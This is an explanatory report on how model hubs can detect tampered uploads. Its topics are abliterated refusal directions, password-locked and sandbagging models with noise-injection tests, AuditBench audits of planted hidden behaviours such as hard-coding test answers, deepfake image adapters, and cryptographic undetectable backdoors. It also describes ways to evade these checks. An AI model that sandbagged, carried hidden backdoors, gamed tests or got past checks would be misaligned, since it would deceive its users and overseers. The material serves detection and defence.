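In many chat models, refusal depends heavily on one direction in the activations. Harmful requests produce activations further along this direction than harmless ones do. Abliteration suppresses the direction across many layers, leaving a pattern that a checker can look for without reading the model's replies. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) combines two measurements of this pattern.

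The activation gap measures how much further along the refusal direction harmful requests fall than harmless ones, averaged over the middle layers. Hurtado divides the upload's gap by the base model's:

ρ = gap(upload) / gap(base model)

A value near 1 means the upload still separates the two kinds of request, and a value near 0 means it mostly no longer does.

The weight energy measures how concentrated the weight difference ΔW is. It comes from the method of Zhong and Raghunathan and uses the strengths σ from the decomposition of ΔW:

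E₁ = average over tables of σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

In the earlier two-by-two example, the strengths were 0.9 and 0.1, so E₁ is 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.99. Suppressing a single direction gives a value close to 1, while harmless training usually gives a lower value because it spreads the change over more directions.

Hurtado combines the measurements by converting each into standard deviations from a reference group's average and adding them: s = z(−ρ) + z(E₁). The activation gap is specific to refusal but can miss removals that involve several directions. The weight energy detects such removals, but it also responds to other concentrated changes, including training that strengthens refusals.

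Hurtado tested the score on 57 public uncensored models and 37 harmless fine-tunes, merges and chat versions. The last two columns give results for model families not used to set the threshold.

| Method | AUROC | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both measurements | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |
| Activation gap only | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Weight energy only | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| Earlier activation scanner, with a trusted base model | 0.66 | 42% | 20% |

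With only 37 harmless models, the actual false positive rate could be from 3% to 22%. None of the 37 had strengthened refusals, and models that do might have caused more false alarms. The uncensored models were all public abliterations, so the results may not apply to a model whose uploader removed the safeguards by other means. The weight energy also stayed high in six Qwen models that lost their refusals through ordinary fine-tuning, which is slight evidence that the results might apply more widely.

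The false alarms limit how a hub can use this score. If 50 uploads in 10,000 are uncensored, as in the 10a Labs census, the check would find about 45 of them and wrongly flag about 1,100 others. Most of the 45 could be identified as uncensored from their names alone. Hurtado recommends that a flag lead to a review, not a rejection. A refusal test would be a sensible next step.

The check also needs the right base model. In one test, Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the pretrained version instead of the original chat version, and the weight energy fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough to flag the model. But an uploader can deliberately make both measurements look normal by naming an already uncensored model as the base, which worked for both models Hurtado tried. A hub should therefore identify the base model itself rather than rely on the uploader's claim.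 Even then, a determined uploader could evade the check, since Hurtado also trained a small model to pass it while still answering harmful requests.

### What a hub should do with uncensored models

Some people have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Users also complain that ordinary chatbots refuse innocent requests. Researchers need models without safeguards to build detectors, and Hurtado's test would have been much harder without the 57 public ones it used.

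Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the automated removal tool, told NPR that AI models are tools, much like search engines. He objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable and fears that the powerful will keep unrestricted models for themselves if nobody else can have them.

The case for restricting these models is based on how people use them. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use uncensored models and classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or malware. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. WYSU cites a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives. Counter-terrorism researcher Samuel Hunter worries most about models that encourage isolated people to carry out their plans.

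This evidence shows that some users have harmful aims, but not how much the models help them. The models run on private computers, so nobody can observe most of their use. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) say that open models significantly benefit research and transparency, but that technical methods for preventing their misuse are still immature.

Hugging Face's rules leave room for judgement. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes a clause from May 2026 that restricts "content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". The clause doesn't mention uncensored models. It could be read to cover any model that will write malware on request, but Hugging Face evidently doesn't read it that way, since such models appear on its trending list. According to ConductAtlas, uploaders must also take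 steps to minimise the risk that their content could produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, and the company can remove content and close accounts.

When users report a high-risk model, Hugging Face considers making it less visible, asking its owner to restrict access or make it private, or disabling access itself, according to the company's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023). Lin and colleagues say that Hugging Face acts only after such reports. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes in *Hugging Face* that people reportedly still upload harmful models, although the company says it removes those that break its rules.

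The hub's "Not For All Audiences" tag, which makes visitors click through a warning, is a poor label for missing safeguards. Only 16.5% of the models that UFinder labelled uncensored carried it. Lin's team treats the tag as a sign that Hugging Face found a violation, but according to the newsletter, users propose it and the model's owner accepts it, to warn of violent or sexual content.

A specific label would be more useful than a general one because a company choosing a model for its customers would know which ones to avoid. It would give little extra help to people looking for an uncensored model, because they can already find thousands by name. It could help them find uncensored models that aren't named as such, but those would be a small addition.

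Gated access, where users have to identify themselves or ask permission, would discourage some casual misuse and leave a record, but it would reduce users' privacy somewhat. Removing models from the hub makes most sense when their makers advertise them for crime. Removing every uncensored model would also take them away from legitimate users and give uploaders a reason to stop labelling their models honestly. The hub would then depend on the refusal and weight checks, which are much less reliable than a truthful title.

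### Why copies outlast a deleted model

Gating or deleting a repository affects only the files in it. Other users have made an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original uncensored model in the 10a Labs census. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies under other people's accounts. A copy contains its own weights, so it keeps working after the original is deleted. It doesn't inherit the original's access controls, and a list of banned hashes would miss it.

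One of the three largest redistributors, responsible for 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says these models persist as further copies elsewhere but doesn't count how many survived.

A hub could search for copies before it deletes an original. Many copies are labeled with their parent model, and the hub could compare the weights of the rest with the original's, though rounding would make this less exact. It could also act against the largest redistributors, since three accounts made half the copies. But one of those three has published more than 26,000 models, and only 364 of them were in the census, so closing the account would mostly remove harmless files.

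Even a thorough search would cover only one hub. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the models they identified had spread to five other platforms. Among the GitHub applications in the 10a Labs study, 43% mention Ollama, a separate service for downloading and running models, and only 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Weidmann is working to keep his tool available if hubs start removing abliterated models. Deletion can make an uncensored model harder for newcomers to find, but it doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

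## Detecting undisclosed capabilities and concepts

To test for an undisclosed capability, a hub first has to guess its subject, whereas it already knows roughly what to ask when testing for missing refusals. The capability may be a body of knowledge, such as what Mirefield-8B-Chat learned about industrial control systems from hidden training. In an image model, it may be a visual concept, such as a particular woman's face.

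Sometimes the uploader has left the capability out of the description. A direct question about the subject will usually reveal it, but someone has to think to ask. Other times, a developer tried to erase the capability and only partly succeeded. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger, et al., 2024) cites a growing body of work showing that many "unlearning" methods only hide a capability, and that users can often recover it with a cleverly worded prompt. An uploader can also lock a capability behind a password, so that the model looks incompetent to anyone without the password.

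Greenblatt and colleagues define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and they consider the capability hidden from anyone who doesn't know such a prompt. This makes it very hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt that nobody has tried might still bring it out.

### Unlocking a capability with a little training

Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models to test whether further training can reveal capabilities that prompting does not. They trained a capable model of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when a password appeared before and after a question, and otherwise to imitate the answers of a much weaker model. The main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining faults in programs and answering multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

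On the three tasks with longer answers, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on the exam questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker Llama model, the locked model outperformed that Llama model but often stayed well below its full ability, however many examples the researchers used. A hub would therefore need someone who can write expert answers about attacking industrial control systems, and those answers would themselves be dangerous.

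Training on one locked subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject that had never been locked had little effect. If mirefield locked only its material on control systems, a hub probably couldn't expose it by training the model on harmless history questions. The hub would have to guess a subject that mirefield had locked and train the model on that.

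Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training without expert answers, using only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, the researchers trained it on 64 of the best answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability on code and on explaining faults. It worked much worse on maths because the locked model imitated a weak model that was very bad at maths, so there were few correct answers to reward. An uploader who makes a model fail completely on a subject would defeat this version.

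A hub also has to make sure that its training revealed an existing skill rather than taught a new one. One example is unlikely to teach a model to program, but several hundred could teach it a lot about a narrow subject. The hub could give the base model the same training and see whether it improves as much as the uploaded model.

The locks in these experiments may have been easier to open than real ones. The researchers added most of them by fine-tuning a finished model. When they trained very small models with the lock from the start, unlocking took two to four times as many examples. They also didn't try to make a model resist further training, which a determined uploader might do.

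### Adding noise to the weights

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) describes a test that needs no example answers. Small random changes to the weights should lower the score of a model performing at its full ability. If a model is deliberately underperforming, the changes may disrupt whatever suppresses the skill before they damage the skill itself, which would raise the model's score.

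The tester first measures the model's normal score b on a benchmark. The tester then adds a random number to each weight, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with spread σ, and runs the benchmark again. Tice and colleagues raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and repeated the whole series five times with different random numbers. If m is the best score in a series, the improvement ratio is:

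φ = m / b

They used the highest ratio from the five series. The table shows some of their results. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions testing hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Why it underperformed | Test | Ratio when honest | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Instructed to in the prompt | WMDP | 1.07 | 1.18 |
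| Phi-3-medium | Instructed to in the prompt | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | Password lock | GSM8K | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Password lock | WMDP | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large | Read that a high score would prevent its release | GSM8K | 1.08 | 1.52 |

A simple classifier using only these ratios distinguished honest from underperforming models with 96.2% accuracy, including on models left out of its training. It classified both password-locked models correctly.

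This is encouraging, but only two of the models had a password lock. Most of the others were ordinary models with an instruction to fail, and noise may disrupt an instruction more easily than a lock. The ratio can also mislead, since a rise from 4% to 20% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give 5. Taking the best of about 500 scores will also push the ratio a little above 1 even for an honest model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a ratio of 1.14 on GSM8K when it was honest and 1.18 on WMDP when it was not, so a hub would have trouble choosing one threshold for every test.

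The tester needs a benchmark on the hidden subject, but no better answers than the benchmark provides. WMDP would be a reasonable choice for a hub worried about weapons and cyberattacks, though it might miss mirefield's narrower material. Tice and colleagues warn that harder tasks, such as software engineering, may depend on more fragile skills that noise destroys before it breaks the lock. If the subject were merely missing from mirefield's model card, there would be no lock to break, and running the right benchmark without noise would be enough.

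### Auditing a model without knowing the subject

An auditor can instead explore a model freely and guess what is wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 56 models with planted behaviours. The behaviours are habits more than capabilities, but some are close to what a hub would worry about. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another puts exploitable flaws into the scoring programs it writes for training other AI systems.

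The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, one per model. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on 40,000 documents that described it. Many of these models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them again not to disclose it, using either a milder or a stronger method. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing disclosure produced 56 models.

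The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that each model had a planted behaviour but not which one. After a fixed amount of investigation it made ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Audits with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied openings | 58.0% |
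| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Having the model write the user's next message works like the first step of Microsoft's trigger scanner. One AuditBench model gives only praise to researchers at Anthropic, and the users it invented kept mentioning that they worked there. The agent then claimed to work for different companies and discovered the favouritism.

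Interpretability tools, which try to explain a model's activations, were less helpful. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into thousands of features that people or language models can label. In audits of one model, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 audits with this tool and 1 of 16 without it. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the agent a subject to ask about. But the agent found the bias in 15 of 16 audits of that model by continuing raw text with a helper model. Across all the models, sparse autoencoders helped little.

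The agent also often failed to use helpful evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code. A person might have done better. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective of exploiting errors in its reward system. In another exercise, teams that could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

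How the uploader trained the model greatly affected audit success. Averaged over all the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing. The average fell to 22.2% on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An attacker would presumably choose the second combination.

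These rates also count an audit as a success if just one of its ten guesses is right. A hub would get ten guesses for a harmless upload too, and the benchmark doesn't provide a false positive rate because all 56 of its models have something to find. The guesses are probably most useful as leads. If one of the ten guesses for Mirefield-8B-Chat were "knows a lot about industrial control systems", the hub could follow it up with ordinary questions, a suitable benchmark with added noise, or a little training. Agents more capable than Haiku 4.5 may also make better use of the tools.

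### Searching image models for a concept

Hub operators may want to find every uploaded image model that contains a known concept. *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?* (2025) presents ProbeLog, a search method for image classifiers that doesn't rely on their descriptions. A classifier has a separate output for each thing it can recognise, and the uploader may have labelled these outputs badly or not at all.

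ProbeLog runs every classifier on the same fixed set of pictures, called probes, and describes each output by the list of how strongly it responds to each probe. To search for a word such as "dog", ProbeLog uses a separate model to score how well each probe matches the word, then finds the outputs whose response lists are most similar to this list of scores.

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers and only four probes:

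| Probe | Match with the word "dog" | Unlabelled output 1 | Unlabelled output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a park | 0.30 | 8 | −1 |
| Cat | 0.22 | 2 | −1 |
| Car | 0.16 | −1 | 7 |
| Beach | 0.16 | −1 | −1 |

The lists use different scales, so the search compares their patterns using correlation, which subtracts each list's average and adjusts for its spread. Output 1 has a correlation of 0.99 with the word "dog", and output 2 has −0.50. The search would therefore return the first classifier, even if its description mentioned only cats. The probes don't have to come from the classifier's own training data.

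Across five search settings, ProbeLog's top result was correct in 26% to 73% of searches, and at least one of its top five was correct in 44% to 93%. Describing each classifier as a whole, instead of one output at a time, gave a correct top result in at most 21% of searches. A hub could use ProbeLog to shortlist models for a person to check, but a failed search would be weak evidence that no upload contains the concept.

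The tests used concepts that the classifiers were openly trained to recognise, not ones that an uploader had tried to hide. An uploader could probably hide a concept from ProbeLog by merging its output with another, or by making the output respond only to pictures with a particular mark. Hubs worry most about generators, but ProbeLog needs an output for each concept, and an image generator produces pixels, so it has no "dog" output to examine.

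Most people customise an image generator with an adapter, and a hub could try to identify the concept an adapter adds from its weights. PEFTGuard already does something similar for backdoors in language models. The hub would need a large collection of reliably labelled image adapters to train a classifier that predicts whether a new adapter was made to depict, say, a real person. PEFTGuard performed unevenly on unfamiliar attacks, so such a classifier might do badly on adapters made with different settings or for a different base model.

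### Models made to imitate real people

A hub could find many models that make sexual images of real people without using any of these methods. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, studied the metadata of thousands of image models on Hugging Face and Civitai, which specialises in image generation. They looked for variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of image generator, that produce images of identifiable people.

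The Social Science Research Council's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, a notice of research from the Oxford Internet Institute, reports nearly 35,000 deepfake image generator variants on one platform alone. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, an average of roughly 430 times each. Most targeted women.

The count relies on metadata, so it covers models whose uploaders made their purpose fairly clear. A hub could find the same models with a text search, much as it can find uncensored language models by name. The count doesn't show how many other uploads depict a real person under an invented name. It also doesn't show how many people used the models to make sexual images, since some would have wanted ordinary portraits.

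### The law on generating images as a test

The most direct way to test a suspicious image model is to prompt it for harmful images and inspect the output. But when the images would show child sexual abuse, making even one may be a serious crime. In a document on the bill that changed British law, the UK Parliament says that developers therefore can't tell when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix has worked.

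In November 2025, the British government proposed letting technology companies and child safety charities act as "authorised testers", according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Hanson (2025) explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the scheme also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government planned for a group of experts to oversee the testing, keep illegal images from leaking and look after the researchers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

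The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Testers can use the Act's defence only if a minister has made regulations that authorise them. A hub or researcher would need to check that the regulations are in force and cover them before relying on the scheme.

The same Act creates an offence aimed at AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse material. In August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked the England and Wales version of this offence as "prospective", meaning it had not yet taken effect.

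Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has prohibited companies and individuals from supplying AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also prohibits supplying a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. These steps can include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse and filtering its output. Using any AI system to make this material is also illegal. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

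Developers may still build models that are technically able to make such images. The regulation takes into account that open-source developers can't correct downloaded copies as easily as a website can correct its own service. It is less clear how the ban applies to a hub, because the ban covers AI "systems" and an adapter can't make an image until someone combines it with a base model. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). These guidelines may settle the question.

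European rules give testing only limited protection. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting abuse images, explains that the ban on child abuse material allows a defence under national law, which can cover authorised testing. A hub therefore has to check the law in each country where it tests. For adult images, a tester could ask the depicted person for consent, but that is hardly practical for 35,000 models.

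### Checks that avoid making illegal images

A hub can examine the training data instead of the output. Hotlines and police keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, and a program can compare a dataset with these lists without anyone looking at the pictures. A match would be strong evidence that the dataset contains abuse images. But few uploaders publish their data, and an adapter that depicts one person may need only a small set of private photographs, which are unlikely to be on the lists. Some training programs also write the most common words from the training captions into the adapter file, where a scanner can read them, but an uploader who wants to hide the subject can delete those words.

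Lawful prompts can reveal part of what a model has learned. To find out whether an adapter depicts a real person, a tester can ask for ordinary clothed portraits and compare the faces with photographs of people who have asked the hub for protection. A tester can also check separately whether a model produces adult nudity and whether it produces ordinary pictures of children. Many general-purpose models can do both, so this alone is weak evidence of abuse. An adapter that makes its base model much more likely to produce both would deserve more suspicion.

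The hub could also examine an image generator's activations. These models usually start with random noise and remove it over a series of steps, guided by the prompt. A checker can record the activations during the early steps and stop before a recognisable picture forms. A classifier trained on lawful adult images could then estimate whether the finished image would have shown nudity, even though the prompt asked for something innocent. This would detect a model that sexualises people by default. The prompts should be lawful, because the hub could otherwise face a legal dispute over whether a half-finished image counts as an image.

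These checks seem to have no published detection or false positive rates for real uploads to a hub. They also examine one upload at a time, but users can combine several. For example, a user could combine a portrait adapter for a particular actress, containing nothing sexual, with an adult image model that cannot produce her likeness. Both uploads could pass every check, because the ability to make sexual images of her would first exist on the user's computer.

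## What inspection of weights cannot prove

Every scanner described so far misses some backdoors, and for some kinds of model, no practical scanner can catch them all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this using the mathematics behind modern cryptography. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The company can then charge applicants for these changes, and the bank's tests won't reveal the backdoor.

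### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two training programs. The honest one produces a clean model h. The dishonest one produces a model h̃ and a key, and anyone with the key can turn an input x into a very similar input x′ that gets a different answer. An inspector A receives one of the two models and decides whether to flag it. The backdoor is undetectable if every inspector that runs in polynomial time satisfies:

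|Pr[A flags h̃] − Pr[A flags h]| ≤ negl(n)

The first probability is the inspector's detection rate and the second is its false positive rate, so an undetectable backdoor makes the two practically equal. A scanner that flags 90% of the backdoored models will also flag about 90% of the clean ones. The number n sets the length of the key. "Polynomial time" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³, and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any such power. The time limit matters because an inspector with unlimited time could try every key.

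An inspector with query access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. An inspector with full access also has the weights, as a hub does.

### The 2022 theorems

The theorem for query access uses digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of the secret key can make. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model beside its ordinary network. If one part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the checker overrides the model's answer. Otherwise the model behaves exactly as before. Only the attacker has the secret key, so nobody else can find an input on which the altered model and the original differ.

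Even an inspector who can read the whole network, including the public key, can't produce a signed input that triggers the backdoor. Trigger inversion would therefore fail, as would ordinary testing. Collecting examples doesn't help either, because a person who has seen many signed inputs still can't sign a new one. But an inspector with full access might recognise the part of the network that checks signatures, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues don't try to hide.

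To fool an inspector with full access, the attacker instead tampers with the random numbers used in training. Some simple networks have a first layer of random weights that training never changes. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Telling this distribution apart from true randomness would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The attacker leaves the training data and the rest of the training program unaltered.

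| Backdoor | Inspector's access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | Queries only | Any classifier, however its maker trained it | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) |
| Hidden pattern in a cosine network | Full | Networks with one hidden layer, trained by a method called Random Fourier Features | Some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers |
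| Hidden pattern in a ReLU network | Full | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights and a common on-off activation | Sparse PCA is hard (finding a few related measurements hidden in random data) |

An auditor who repeats the training with the attacker's random numbers will get identical weights and won't detect the backdoor. To rule out these backdoors, someone other than the trainer has to supply the random numbers, or the trainer has to prove that it drew them fairly. With the hidden patterns, unlike the signature checker, the attacker makes the same change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can copy it.

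### How far the theorems reach

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a backdoor. The advice is sensible, but their full-access theorems cover a much narrower case. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proofs require a single layer with weights drawn from a known random distribution. A pretrained model has many layers, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of its weights. The 2022 theorems therefore neither establish nor rule out that mirefield could put an undetectable backdoor in Mirefield-8B-Chat.

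A later paper, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024), covers more models, but under different assumptions. The publisher trains a network by any method and then obfuscates it, rewriting it so that it gives the same answers but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect trade secrets. If one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist, an attacker can add a backdoor that an inspector with full access can't detect. The result extends to language models if the attacker also has a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

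The proof compares a backdoored obfuscated model with a clean obfuscated model, so it doesn't apply if honest publishers release their models without obfuscation. Such obfuscation is also far too slow to use now. A hub could refuse obfuscated networks.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover networks with many layers and don't need obfuscation. Their backdoor lets the attacker change an input substantially while the model's output stays almost the same, which could help a forbidden item pass as a permitted one. The network has to meet three conditions:

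- Its first layer is a random table, fixed throughout training, that compresses n numbers into a much smaller number m.
- Its later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much.
- Its inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

For these networks, even an inspector with unlimited time can beat guessing by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound is small only if the first layer compresses its input heavily, so that m is much smaller than n. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, m was 256 and n was 784, which gives 0.57, so the theorem provides only a weak guarantee at that size. The paper leaves a precise estimate to future work. Language models normally train their first layer, so they don't meet the theorem's conditions.

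Bogdanov and colleagues also report that people without the key to the 2022 cosine-network backdoor can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more strongly than the attacker's inputs do. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no ability that others lack.

### Faster algorithms and the assumptions

Most of these results assume that some problem is hard, so the advances of 2026 could in principle undo them. The most famous advance concerns 3-SAT, which asks whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. The exponential time hypothesis was that the worst cases take exponential time (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and a day later Anthropic published its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which includes a computer-checked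 proof.

The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, but the running time can still grow faster than any polynomial. For n = 10,000, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a trillion, and one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10^3010. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/√log n) steps, with logarithms to base 2, needs about 10^826, which is vastly fewer than 2ⁿ but still far too many to run. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the refutation doesn't establish that P equals NP, which would require a polynomial algorithm.

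One-way functions only require that no polynomial-time algorithm can reverse them, so a faster but still super-polynomial algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't rule them out. It may not even speed up an attack, because an inspector would first have to translate key recovery into 3-SAT, which usually adds variables. If an n-bit key needs n² variables, the 2^(n/√log n) algorithm would take longer than trying all 2ⁿ keys for large enough n.

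Planted clique, the problem behind the sparse PCA assumption, is a useful precedent. The task is to find a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random network. Computer scientists have long known an algorithm that takes roughly n^(log n) steps, where n is the number of nodes in the network. This is far fewer than exponential, but they still treat the problem as hard because n^(log n) grows faster than any polynomial.

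The lattice assumptions have come closer to being broken. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to apply the new 3-SAT methods to a family of lattice problems related to the one behind the cosine network. For versions with a regular structure, the translation into 3-SAT stays small enough for the attack to take less than exponential time. The running time is still far from polynomial, and the fixed overhead is so large that Smart gives no key size at which the attack would beat existing ones.

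Smart's attack does not affect the main theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues, which assumes only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves lattice problems. One variant also assumes that some sub-exponential algorithms fail to solve them. That variant probably still holds, because such assumptions normally rule out only running times like 2^(n^c) for some c below 1, and Smart's attack takes longer.

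If 3-SAT had a polynomial-time algorithm, one-way functions would not exist, and the 2022 theorems, which depend on them, would no longer apply. The networks that Bogdanov and colleagues describe would still look clean, because that part of their proof doesn't limit the inspector's time, but anyone could find the inputs that only the attacker can find now.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

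A user may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method grew out of a technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs, and a user wants 27 + 58. The user picks a random number, say 40, and asks the program for 27 + 40, then 58 − 40, and then the sum of the two answers. If all three answers are right, the result is 85, the correct sum. This happens about 61% of the time, so after many tries with different random numbers, the most common result is very likely correct, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs are faulty.

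The same approach works for a model if the correct answers follow a suitable rule, such as lying close to a linear function. In that case, the defender picks two random points on a line through the input in question and uses the model's answers there to predict what its answer should be at the input. The defender repeats this and takes the median prediction. An attacker who has corrupted the model's answer to one particular application gains little, because the defender never relies on that answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for polynomial functions and for a class that includes shallow decision trees.

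The defender needs only query access to the model. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a sample of correctly labelled cases. The attacker can choose the model but cannot change the correct answers, and security depends mainly on the assumption that those answers follow such a rule. The proofs also require inputs from a known distribution, typically a uniform one.

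No comparable rule is known for a chat model. A user who asks Mirefield-8B-Chat for a payment program can't reconstruct a safe answer from its replies to random other requests. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had earlier proposed adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input, and an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change.

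### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. They set this up as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
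4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

If the defender has unlimited time, its chance of winning depends on the VC dimension d of the class of functions. This measures how flexible the class is, and equals the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender's best chance of winning is max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)), where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects and Θ hides a constant factor. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in 10 million, dε is 0.0001 and the defender nearly always wins. If dε is large, the defender may do no better than a coin toss.

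The defender wins by repeatedly learning a new function, each time from a small sample of the suspect function's outputs. The backdoor affects so few inputs that most samples don't include it, and most of the new functions therefore behave like the original function without the backdoor. The defender finds the new functions' most common output on the input in question and rejects the input if the suspect function's output is different.

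Defending against a backdoor by inspecting a model's weights can take exponential time in general. Christiano and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time defence exists for any class of functions that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn from examples. But if one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist, no polynomial-time defence works for all circuits of polynomial size. Neural networks can imitate any of these circuits, so a defender who knows only that the model is a neural network has no general guarantee of an efficient defence.

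The assumption that the trigger is chosen at random is also strong. Christiano and colleagues need it because an attacker who picks the trigger can hide a backdoor too easily, and mirefield would pick its own trigger. Like WeightWatch, the defence checks one input at a time, so it would suit a company that runs the model more than a hub that hosts it.

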